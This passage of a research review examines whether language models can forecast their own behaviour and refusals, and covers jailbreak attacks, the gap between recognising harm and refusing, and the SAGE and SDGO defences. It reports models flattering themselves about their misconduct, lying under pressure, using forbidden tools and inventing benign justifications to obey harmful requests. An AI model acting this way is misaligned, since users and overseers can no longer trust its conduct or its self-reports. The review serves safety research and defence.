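| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More training data didn't close the gap either. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

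After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, the researchers also changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where GPT-4o's responses had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions were therefore not based only on what it had learned about its old behaviour.

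The models did worse on questions about long responses. Most were no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the length of a response, the name of a story's main character or whether a film review would be favourable. They could learn to predict whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", but other models could learn this just as well. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o reached 76.5% after training on a record of Llama's behaviour.

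The "Are you sure?" result is the most relevant of these to jailbreaks, because it concerns whether a model gives way to pressure from a user. It shows no privileged access. The experiment provides no direct evidence on refusals, because the researchers never asked models to predict them, and they left refused prompts out of both training and scoring.

### A simpler explanation

A sceptic could say that this training teaches something much less interesting than self-knowledge. The model may learn to ignore the words "suppose you were asked", process the quoted prompt as usual, and report the second character of the answer it was about to give. A second model that did the same would report a character from its own, different answer, so it would be worse at predicting the first model's.

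Binder and colleagues recognised that a model could succeed this way if they simply asked it to reproduce its response, so they asked about a property of the response instead. But this only adds one step to the shortcut. Self-simulation, the mechanism they suggest, is almost the same, since the model works out its response internally and then computes the property. The disagreement is mostly about whether this counts as introspection.

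The shortcut would also explain the other results. Training that changes how a model responds to prompts would automatically change its answers to questions that quote those prompts. A model can't work out a whole story before writing its first word, so we would expect it to fail on questions about long responses.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report a small experiment that supports this reading. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to use arbitrary words as the first or second word of its answers to 500 prompts. After this training, the model was better at predicting its first or second word when asked, although the training had included no such questions. The test was fairly easy, however, because the researchers restricted the model's output to the 50 words used in training.

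Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma if it were allowed to reason first. If the model had treated this as the original question, its predictions should have resembled its immediate answers, but they were closer to the choices it made after reasoning. However, closeness was measured with KL divergence, which penalizes confident errors heavily, so GPT-5.2's predictions may have scored better only because they were less confident than its immediate answers.

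Naphade and colleagues also found that, without any fine-tuning, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Their four tasks included predicting a particular word of a response and guessing which of five similar questions had produced a response, but not predicting refusals.

For someone who only wants accurate forecasts, the shortcut is good enough as long as a quoted prompt triggers the same processing as a real one. Quoted direct requests may often do this. A refusal usually shows in the first few words, so predicting it is more like predicting the second character of a response than the plot of a story. Jailbreaks are harder because many work through framing, and quoting a jailbreak inside a question about refusal changes the framing. A story that gets a model to comply when sent as a request might have no such effect when the model is asked to assess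 it.

### Asking the same question about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar ran a much broader test on models that had no training in self-prediction. They used nine base models but counted them as twelve, because they tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning.

Their nine evaluations measure how often a model does something under different conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the model answers exam questions, the user insists that a different option is right, and the researchers record how often the model abandons a correct answer. Each exam subject is one condition. Other evaluations test whether models lie under pressure, discriminate by demographic group, choose a wrong answer because it earns more points, or break an airline's rules when a customer demands it.

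A predictor estimates the rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the estimated and measured rates. A score of 1 means the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A predictor that gives the same rate for every condition also scores 0.

#### How much there was to predict

Even a perfect predictor wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are noisy. A rate based on 20 exam questions could easily have come out a few points higher or lower. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect predictor would achieve, for each model on each evaluation. They excluded cases where the noise outweighed the real variation or the model behaved identically under every condition.

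They also estimated how much of the variation was specific to each model. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling, the model-specific share is

1 − (r / c)².

If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for exam accuracy, where all models do worse on the same subjects, to about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. A model can't show much self-knowledge on exam accuracy because almost nothing about its results is specific to it. Its failure to predict when it would break the airline's rules is more informative, although that evaluation has only seven test conditions.

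#### The correlations

The table gives average correlations across models and evaluations.

| What the predictor had | Who made the prediction, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates on other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
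| The model's measured rates on other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | No model; a simple average | +0.53 |

Models could predict almost nothing useful about themselves from a description alone. Seeing the exact questions helped, but their predictions about themselves still reached only about 27% of the noise ceiling in the median case. These predictions were also no better than their predictions about AI agents in general. The difference was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03), so a large advantage for self-prediction is unlikely.

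The +0.35 for other models' self-predictions overstates how well any one model predicts, because averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's predictions at a time. These correlated at +0.27 with the predictor's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, a difference of only 0.02.

The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 has a similar problem, since Claude may be better at reading records than some of the models it was predicting. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by having six models read their own records and each other's. The average correlation was +0.24 when models read their own records and +0.25 when they read another model's, so models gained no advantage from reading their own.

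The +0.53 is mainly useful as a measure of how much of their behaviour models share. Self-predictions don't have to beat it, because it is based on real measurements of other models under the same conditions, which is far more information than any model had when predicting itself.

#### Denial and flattery

PropensityBench gives a model two tools that would both complete a task, forbids one of them as harmful, and applies increasing pressure to finish. When given a description of the test and asked how often they would use the forbidden tool, models almost always answered zero. Five of six smaller models still answered zero for every condition after reading a full account of how the pressure would build. The models whose behaviour varied enough to score underestimated how often they would use the forbidden tool by 42 percentage points on average.

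Zero was the correct forecast for a few models. GPT-5.5 and the reasoning version of Sonnet 5 never used the forbidden tool in the ten test conditions. They couldn't be included in the correlation because their behavior did not vary. The blanket denial is therefore a problem mainly because models gave it whether or not it was true.

Models gave more varied answers when asked about AI agents in general than when asked about themselves. When they could see the exact test material, their predictions about AI agents in general had a correlation of +0.43 with their own behaviour on PropensityBench, compared with +0.06 for their predictions about themselves. The models evidently had some information about which situations lead to misuse, but didn't use it when the question was about them.

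Blandfort and Pawar found that predictions from a description were 0.15 lower when models predicted their own behaviour, across the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models' predictions about themselves were 0.07 higher. Blandfort and Pawar call this a self-flattering bias. The next table shows how far the average prediction was above or below the measured rate.

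| Harmful behaviour | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| Choosing a wrong answer for points | −0.02 | +0.31 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Lying under pressure | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | −0.33 | −0.17 |

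Flattering predictions aren't always less accurate. When asked about choosing a wrong answer for points, models were nearly right about themselves on average and far too pessimistic about AI agents in general. Across all nine evaluations, the average absolute error was 0.25 for predictions about themselves and 0.27 for the general ones. Asking about AI agents in general removes much of the flattering bias but doesn't make a typical prediction more accurate. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it deserves a bit less confidence than the comparisons they had planned.

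In a follow-up on wording, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the question was in how many of 100 situations "you" would do something, compared with 49% when the only change was to replace "you" with an AI assistant. This suggests the bias may arise because models answer a question about "you" with a statement of policy ("I would not do that") instead of the requested frequency.

When a model forecasts whether it will comply with a harmful request, the flattering answer is "I would refuse". Two of Gondil's four models leaned toward that answer, but the other two leaned the opposite way, so the bias toward flattering answers may not apply consistently to refusals.

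#### Evidence for some self-knowledge

One result suggests a small amount of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model's predictions about itself helped to predict its behaviour after accounting for other models' behaviour. Predictions made from a description did not, but predictions made from the exact questions had a remaining correlation of +0.12 (95% interval +0.05 to +0.20), mostly due to the evaluations of demographic bias and sycophancy.

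The +0.12 could come from something other than self-knowledge. A model might notice a feature of the questions that affects AI assistants in general but that the average of this group of models doesn't capture well. The researchers therefore treat a positive result here as necessary but not sufficient for self-knowledge.

Another of their checks fits the shortcut described above. They showed models exam questions and asked them to predict how other models, identified by name, would do. The predictions correlated more strongly with the predictor's own results (+0.28) than with those of the model it was asked about (+0.21). Reading a question seems to prompt the model to try answering it, and that attempt influences its prediction, whichever model it is about. These figures come from the data used to develop the methods, and models' apparent advantage in predicting their own exam accuracy mostly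 disappeared on the final test data.

#### Fine-tuning changes the behaviour it describes

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into four models. They measured how much more readily each model endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant "no", and trained it on examples of its own measured answers. All four became better at predicting this tendency in themselves.

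But the training also changed the tendency, by an average of 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B. A model can therefore learn to describe its earlier behaviour accurately and be wrong about its current behaviour. The researchers say that this partly happened to Llama, though their published figures fit Qwen2.5 72B better. Qwen's predictions correlated at +0.95 with its behaviour before the training, which it was trained to predict, and at +0.85 with its behaviour afterwards. For Llama, the figures were +0.74 and +0.93, so its predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour.

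Training can also make a model seem to know itself better by making it behave more like other models. After the training, the correlation between Llama's predictions and its actual behaviour on the demographic bias evaluation rose by 0.22. But the correlation for a prediction based only on other models' behaviour also rose, by 0.13, because Llama had become more like them. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect better self-knowledge.

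In a separate experiment, the researchers followed Binder and colleagues in training models to predict properties of single responses. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for how well it described its general tendencies only rose from +0.18 to +0.19. Predicting a response to a given prompt and knowing one's general tendencies may therefore be different abilities. The researchers hypothesize, but haven't tested, that the computation triggered by a prompt already contains information about the likely response, whereas no single computation represents a rate across many situations.

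#### What this means for refusals

The study is strong evidence against trusting a model's general account of itself, but weaker evidence about compliance forecasts, because the researchers scored predicted rates across conditions rather than forecasts of what a model will do with one prompt. Even when models saw the exact questions and made a separate prediction for each, the researchers averaged those predictions within each condition before scoring them.

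None of the nine evaluations measures whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists jailbreaks. PropensityBench comes closest, but it tests long tasks in which the model uses tools. Models had to predict their behaviour in these tasks from the opening situation, which is harder than predicting whether they would refuse a single message.

### Predictors that never ask the model

Outsiders can predict refusals to some extent from a prompt's wording, without asking the model anything. In 2023, Reuter and Schulze trained a small classifier to predict from the text of a prompt whether ChatGPT would refuse it, and it was right 76% of the time. This early result is now mainly of historical interest, since both the chatbot and the classifier are far behind current systems.

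In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predict how vulnerable a whole model is. They sent 2,622 prompts, nearly all of them jailbreak attempts, to 79 models and recorded how often each model complied. To assess a new model, they send it a small sample of the prompts, turn its responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and find the models whose responses are most similar. They then estimate the new model's compliance rate from the known rates of those models.

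With 50 prompts, this method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.87, where random guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect method 1. The score rose to 0.94 when the researchers combined the estimate with the share of the 50 prompts that had worked on the new model. That share received 84% of the weight in the combination, compared with only 17% when a single prompt was tested. Other models' behaviour is therefore most useful when the new model has had very little testing.

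Responses to harmless prompts were about as useful for placing a model relative to other models as responses to a typical category of harmful prompts. Helm and colleagues conclude that models have a general behavioural character that affects how vulnerable they are to jailbreaks. These scores rely on searching responses for refusal phrases, but success rates measured that way correlated strongly (0.86) with those from a language model judge.

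This method sets a standard for models' claims about themselves. A model's claim that it is hard to jailbreak, for example, is useful only if it gives us more information than a comparison with similar models would. The method doesn't predict whether a particular jailbreak will work.

### How accurate forecasts and weak self-knowledge fit together

A model can forecast its own refusals well with little self-knowledge, because assistants agree on most requests. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and all assistants refuse the same 300, answer the same 600, and differ on the other 100. A forecaster relying only on how assistants usually behave would get the 900 shared cases right and guess about half of the others correctly, for an accuracy of 95%. A model with enough self-knowledge to get 70 of the 100 disputed cases right would score 97%, so overall accuracy barely distinguishes the two.

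The two kinds of study also measure different things. An accuracy score gives full credit for predicting that a model will refuse to help with a bomb and answer a history question. Blandfort and Pawar instead test whether a model can tell which of several similar conditions will lead it to misbehave more often, and compare its predictions with general predictions. A forecaster could easily score well on accuracy but do badly on that comparison.

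Finally, a model forecasting whether it will comply with a prompt can read that prompt, so it may forecast more accurately by simply starting to process the prompt as if it were real. A question about general tendencies includes no such prompt. The fine-tuning results suggest that this difference is substantial, although they involve properties such as the second word of a response, not refusals.

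### An experiment to tell them apart

Prompts on which models disagree are the most useful for separating self-knowledge from general knowledge. An experimenter could collect several thousand borderline requests and jailbreaks, send each one to about six models at least 20 times in fresh contexts, and keep the prompts that some models usually refuse and others usually answer. The experimenter should use half of the responses to choose the prompts and the other half to score the forecasts, because otherwise some prompts would appear disputed only by chance. Blocks by a provider's separate classifier should also be excluded.

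For every prompt, each model would then estimate the probability that it would comply, that each of the other models would comply, and that a typical AI assistant would comply. All the models should receive the same examples of how each model responded to other prompts, so that none has an advantage from having more information about itself.

Privileged access would mean that most of the models predict themselves better than other models predict them. If one model gave the best forecasts for all six, that would only show that it was the best forecaster. About 400 disputed prompts should be enough to detect a reasonably large advantage. If one forecaster is right on 60% of them and another on 50%, and their errors are independent, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

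The predictions about other models would also help to identify the shortcut. If a model's forecasts for other models resemble its own behaviour more than theirs, reading the prompt is probably triggering its own response. Its forecasts about itself could still be useful, because they would contain information that outsiders lack, but the model would not be able to tell its own tendencies from other models'.

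The clearest test would use jailbreaks that work on only one of the models. If that model relied on general knowledge about assistants, it would predict a refusal, because the other models do refuse. It would need information about itself to predict that these jailbreaks will succeed while still predicting refusal for those that work only on other models.

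## Jailbreaks that models recognise as harmful and then obey

The closest experiments on real jailbreaks test whether a model can recognise harmful prompts, not whether it can predict which ones it will obey. Researchers give the model each jailbreak prompt twice, once to classify as harmful or harmless and once as an ordinary request. The recognition-compliance gap is the share of harmful prompts that the model labels harmful minus the share that it refuses. In some of these experiments, the model labelled every prompt harmful but obeyed most of them.

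### The same prompt, classified and answered

In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) wrapped AdvBench requests in DeepInception, a published jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all of these prompts harmful but refused only 34% of them. That is probably 17 refusals, because the paper's jailbreak tests used 50 AdvBench requests.

A larger comparison in the same paper used five open-weight models and 500 prompts from another attack, ReNeLLM. It took its classification question from the paper that introduced ReNeLLM, and a GPT model was given the same question to judge the responses. A response counted as a successful defence if the judge classified it as harmless, so the "refused" column below may include replies that were off topic or botched.

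| | Labelled harmful | Refused | Labelled harmful but answered | Labelled harmless but refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% | 1.0% |

The gap between the share of prompts a model recognised as harmful and the share it refused ranges from 14 to 79 percentage points. Better recognition didn't reliably bring more refusals, since the larger Llama model recognised far more of the prompts than the smaller one but refused fewer. The smaller Llama's modest gap understates how often its labels and responses disagreed, because the prompts it labelled harmless and then refused partly cancel those it labelled harmful and then answered.

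*SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the same comparison for these five models plus OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and finds a gap in almost all of them. Its classification prompt asks whether a request contains "any potentially negative, dangerous, unethical, illegal, or harmful content" and allows only the answers "Harmful" and "Harmless". Its main example is Qwen2.5 72B, which identified 100% of the prompts as harmful and refused 21%. This is probably the same measurement as in the table above, since the figures, the attack and the number of prompts all match and the two papers share several authors.

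#### Conflicting results for one model

The two papers disagree sharply about how often jailbreaks work on Llama 3.1 8B without any added defence.

| Attack success on Llama 3.1 8B | Ding, Kuang and colleagues | Ding, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 60% | 2% |
| DeepInception | 70% | 2% |
| ReNeLLM | 90% | 60% |
| CodeAttack | 100% | 72% |

The first column comes from searching responses for refusal phrases and the second from GPT-4o's judgements, which could explain some of the difference. But GPT-4o also rated the DeepInception responses in the first paper, giving them an average of 3.68 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The papers also used different samples of requests, and neither paper explains the discrepancy. If the second paper is right, Llama refused 98% of the DeepInception prompts, and the contrast between 100% and 34% almost disappears.

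#### Small and reversed gaps

Ding, Sun and colleagues also tested two models on 480 prompts, made by applying each of those four attacks to 120 AdvBench requests. Their published figures imply that Llama 3.1 8B labelled about 72% of the prompts harmful and refused 66%, while Qwen2.5 7B labelled about 75% harmful and refused 19%.

Llama's gap reversed when the researchers surrounded each prompt with reminders to behave responsibly. Llama then answered only 2% of the prompts after labelling them harmful, and refused 27% after labelling them harmless. A model's harm label can therefore wrongly predict either a refusal or an answer.

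The gap also varies widely on prompts that aren't jailbreaks. *GrandGuard* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot risks to older people, compares the share of prompts that a model flags as unsafe with the share of its responses that are safe. Most models flagged at least 60% of the prompts, and the gap reached 50 percentage points for some of them. Only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models consistently responded safely to more prompts than they flagged. This can be consistent, because a model can answer a risky question safely.

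Compliance also varies by topic. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), open-weight models identified a practice as harmful but still gave substantial guidance on it in 4% of cases for trafficking, 14% for elections, 53% for scientific fraud and 79% for surveillance. The models recognised surveillance as a violation of civil liberties but supplied detailed system designs when the request was framed in operational terms.

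### Reading a harm label as a forecast

If we treat the label "harmful" as a prediction that the model will refuse, then on 100 DeepInception prompts Llama 3.1 8B would predict 100 refusals and be right 34 times. Always predicting compliance would be right 66 times. Because every prompt gets the same label, the label can't be used to tell which ones will succeed. In signal detection terms, its hit rate and false alarm rate are both 100%.

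The ReNeLLM results allow a fuller calculation, because the paper gives the share of prompts with each combination of label and outcome.

| | Accuracy of the label as a forecast | Accuracy of always predicting "comply" | Refused, of those labelled harmful | Refused, of those labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 47.2% | 60% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.2% | 65.0% | 38% | 7% |
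| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.2% | 92.4% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.0% | 79.0% | 21% | none labelled harmless |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.4% | 62.8% | 37% | 5 of 6 prompts |

The two Llama models were more likely to refuse prompts they had labelled harmful, but the labels predicted refusal only weakly. The label's d′ is about 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9 for the 70B model, whereas Gondil's four models scored between 2.40 and 3.51 when they forecast their refusals of direct requests. Qwen2.5 7B was more likely to refuse a prompt it had labelled harmless, though this result is based on only 11 refusals of such prompts.

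These experiments also can't show how well the models recognise harm, because every prompt was harmful. A model that answered "harmful" to everything would score 100%. The wording of the classification question makes this a serious possibility, since almost any odd or elaborate prompt could contain something "potentially negative". A proper test would wrap harmless requests in the same jailbreaks and check whether the model labels them harmless. Ding, Sun and colleagues included such prompts in their training data but don't report how the models classified them.

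Neither paper tested whether models can predict their own compliance. A model that labels a jailbreak harmful could still correctly predict that it would obey it. The results therefore show that harm judgements are a poor substitute for predictions of compliance, but they don't show that models predict compliance badly. If models do make these predictions by judging harm, as Gondil's results suggest, they will wrongly predict refusal for most of these prompts.

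### Reasoning models that notice the harm and answer anyway

Reasoning models can judge a request without a separate classification prompt. Several studies find that these models often write that a request is harmful and then carry it out.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open-weight models whose developers had trained them to reason about mathematics, science or code, without intending to change their safety behaviour. They sent the models 313 direct harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection. The attack success rate was below 5% before the reasoning training and between 60% and 95% after it. The threshold for success was low, at 2 on a harm scale from 1 to 5, so some of these answers may have been only mildly harmful.

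The researchers then added a question after each request, asking whether it was safe or unsafe. The reasoning models called 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. Training on mathematics and code had therefore changed the models' behaviour but barely affected their judgements of harm. An "unsafe" judgement would predict refusal very well for the original models but very poorly for their reasoning versions.

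In many cases, the models first wrote a justification for answering. When asked for ways to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. Justifications like this appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. GPT-5 identified the justifications, with 93.9% precision and 93.0% recall against the researchers' own labels on 250 examples.

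Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found a similar pattern with jailbreaks. They gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, then used one model to judge whether the final answer was harmful and another to judge whether the reasoning had identified a risk. Nearly 80% of the harmful answers they analysed came after the model had identified the risk. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 93.7%.

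These percentages cover only harmful answers, so they don't show how often recognition leads to compliance. We can estimate that rate roughly for Qwen3 32B, which gave harmful answers to 35.2% of WildJailbreak prompts in another of the paper's tests. If about 80% of those answers followed recognition, the model recognised and then obeyed about 28% of all prompts. If it also recognised the harm in every prompt it handled safely, it obeyed about 30% of the prompts it recognised as harmful. If it missed the harm in some of those safely handled prompts, the share would be higher. Recognition in this model's reasoning is therefore better evidence that it will refuse than the ReNeLLM labels were for most models, but it is far from a guarantee.

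Mao and colleagues sorted the failures by how the model justified complying after recognising the harm. In 57% to 59% of cases, depending on the model, it treated a warning or disclaimer as enough to make answering acceptable. In 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the user's purpose as benign, for instance as education. The remaining 2% to 5% involved faulty logic, often because the prompt imposed contradictory rules. A model that would answer with a warning might forecast that it would "handle the request safely", so a forecast question needs to specify whether such an answer counts as compliance.

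*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) gives weaker evidence of recognition. Yang tested nine models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning usually raised attack success. On AdvBench requests, for example, AutoDAN's success against Qwen3 8B rose from 22.9% to 40.2%. Some attacks succeeded less often with reasoning, including one on Qwen3 1.7B whose success fell from 75.6% to 55.2%. Yang also reports that in about 80% of harmful responses the model recognised that the request was harmful.

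The 80% figure comes from searching the responses for a list of words and phrases, including "illegal" and "unethical" but also "never", "is not" and "I must", which could appear in almost any long answer. Yang searched the models' reasoning for explicit safety checks, such as a statement that the model should first assess whether the request was safe, and found them in less than 0.5% of cases. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the models recognised harm.

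### SAGE: judge first, then answer

If a model can recognise a jailbreak when asked to, one obvious defence is to ask it every time. Ding, Kuang and colleagues do this with SAGE, short for Self-Aware Guard Enhancement, which places a fixed set of instructions before the user's prompt:

1. The model checks the meaning of the request for harmful content, including attempts to get around ethical rules.
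2. It breaks the task into parts and checks whether an innocent-looking task contains a harmful one.
3. If it finds anything harmful, it refuses and explains why.
4. If the request is completely safe, it helps as usual.

The model does all of this in one call, without a separate filter to screen the prompt. It also doesn't have to write out its analysis, which saves time but leaves an observer unable to confirm that an ordinary model performs the checks before it starts to answer.

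Attack success fell almost to zero:

| | No defence | SAGE | Attacks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 5% | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 1% | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 1% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 0% | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 0% | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 0% | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 0% | 2 |

A response counts as a successful attack in these rates if it contains no refusal phrase from a fixed list. That favours SAGE, which instructs the model to refuse with the words "I cannot assist with this request", which match the list. However, GPT-4o's harm ratings support the result, with the average falling from 4.01 to 1.28 for Gemma, from 3.68 to 1.08 for Qwen and from 3.20 to 1.06 for Llama.

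The phrase list is more misleading when the researchers remove parts of SAGE to see which matter. Without the rules for responding, CodeAttack's success rate against Gemma was 86% by phrase matching, but GPT-4o gave the responses an average harm rating of 1.16, which is almost completely harmless. Gemma apparently avoided harm without using a listed phrase. So the paper's conclusion that Gemma's defence fails without the response rules doesn't hold for this attack.

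The effect on ordinary harmless requests appears small. Qwen's score on school mathematics problems stayed at 93%, and its score on a broad academic exam fell from 72% to 71%. Ratings of general answers on a 1-to-5 scale fell from 4.70 to 4.42 for Gemma and from 4.56 to 4.44 for Llama. But the paper doesn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, which an overcautious model is most likely to refuse.

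SAGE involves no training, so in one sense all seven attacks were new to it, but its instruction to look for harmful content inside innocent-looking tasks describes several of them quite well. The researchers reworded the instructions twice and got similar results, so the exact wording isn't crucial. They report no attacks designed to defeat SAGE, and they acknowledge that very novel attacks might require changes to its checks.

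Yang tried a related defence on reasoning models. It inserts a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning saying that the model will first determine whether the input is safe and refuse if it isn't. AutoDAN's success rate on AdvBench requests fell from 40.2% to zero for Qwen3 8B, but only from 97.1% to 97.0% for the smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Telling a model to judge safety first may therefore help only if the model is capable enough to judge well or to act on its judgement.

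### SDGO: the model's own judgement as a reward

Ding, Sun and colleagues try to make the safer behaviour permanent through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give responses that earn high rewards. In their method, Self-Discrimination-Guided Optimization (SDGO), the model supplies the rewards itself.

Training uses harmful and harmless requests, some in plain form and some wrapped in AutoDAN, ReNeLLM, DeepInception or CodeAttack. There are three rounds of 2,000 prompts. For each prompt, the current model writes eight responses. The same model then judges whether the request is harmful, whether each response is harmful, and whether each response is appropriate. The reward depends on these judgements:

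| Model's view of the request | Model's view of the response | Reward if appropriate | Reward if inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The appropriateness judgement discourages the model from refusing everything. An unjustified refusal of a harmless request is safe but inappropriate, so it earns −0.5.

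The training algorithm then scores each of the eight responses by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model recognises a jailbreak as harmful, refuses it twice (reward +1) and obeys it six times (reward −1). The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each refusal scores (1 + 0.5) / 0.87 = +1.73, and each harmful response scores (−1 + 0.5) / 0.87 = −0.58. The algorithm makes the refusals more likely and the harmful responses less likely. If all eight responses had been harmful, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing about refusing from this prompt. The researchers therefore sample the responses at different temperatures to make them more varied.

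#### Results on familiar and new attacks

On new AdvBench requests wrapped in the four training attacks, average attack success fell from 34% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 81% to 0% for Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4o judged these responses, so the final scores don't depend on the models' ratings of their own answers.

The researchers also tested two attacks that they had left out of training, with 50 prompts each:

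| | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 6% | 0% | 32% | 4% |
| GPTFuzzer | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The Qwen results are encouraging, though they reflect a fall from just 26 successful prompts to 2. The Llama results show very little, because these attacks had hardly worked on it to begin with. ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, the attacks used in training, also remained ineffective on requests from a different collection, with success rates of at most 5%.

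Both models became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. On 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose from 6% to 10% and Qwen's from 2% to 6%. Scores on mathematics, academic knowledge and following instructions changed by at most three points.

Much of the safety gain doesn't require SDGO's rewards. Ordinary training on responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced attack success to 4% for Llama and 6% for Qwen, although it made Qwen refuse 17% of the safe questions. Putting an example refusal before each prompt reduced Llama's attack success to 0%, but also cut its mathematics score from 88% to 33%. SDGO's main advantage is that it keeps attack success low with less damage to other behaviour.

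#### What happened to the gap

SDGO removed the gap partly by changing the models' harm judgements. Before training, Llama labelled about 72% of the 480 test prompts harmful. After training, it labelled all of them harmful and refused them all. The share that Qwen labelled harmful rose from about 75% to about 99%. The same network judges prompts and responds to them, and training altered both its judgements and its responses.

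After SDGO, treating a model's "harmful" label as a prediction that it will refuse is correct at least 99% of the time on these prompts, because the models refuse nearly everything in the test. Predicting refusal for every prompt would be just as accurate, so these results can't show whether the trained models' labels could be used to identify the rare jailbreak that still works.

### Why recognition doesn't lead to refusal

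One explanation is that the classification prompt makes the model more cautious by telling it to look for harm, which the jailbreak alone doesn't do. SAGE provides some support for this. Even without rules for how to respond to the result, the instruction to check for harm reduced the average harm rating across ReNeLLM and CodeAttack from 4.45 to 2.05 for Gemma, from 4.78 to 2.48 for Qwen and from 4.55 to 1.72 for Llama.

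So part of the measured gap comes from comparing a warned model with an unwarned one. But this difference can't explain why some reasoning models write, without being asked, that a request is harmful and then answer it.

Another explanation is that the jailbreak gives the model a competing task, such as completing a table or playing a character, which may reduce the influence of the harmful content on its answer. Ding, Kuang and colleagues looked for this effect by deleting each word of a prompt and measuring how much the output changed. Words from the original harmful request mattered more when the model had SAGE's instructions, with an overlap score of 0.33 instead of 0.16 for Gemma and Qwen. However, a refusal naturally depends on words such as "hacking" and a story on words such as "create", so the difference may only reflect the fact that the model refused in one case and complied in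 the other.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) provide better evidence in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form and put both into the same role-play prompts. When a role-play prompt overcame a refusal, the model's internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests while the model read them, but the difference weakened just before the answer began. Reversing selected internal changes caused by the role-play restored refusals. This suggests that the role-play prompt interferes with the step from recognising harm to refusing.

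The same study shows why such interference would be hard to forecast. The researchers tested a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions in every combination. A component with little effect by itself could have a large effect alongside the others, so a forecaster can't judge each part of a jailbreak separately and add up the results.

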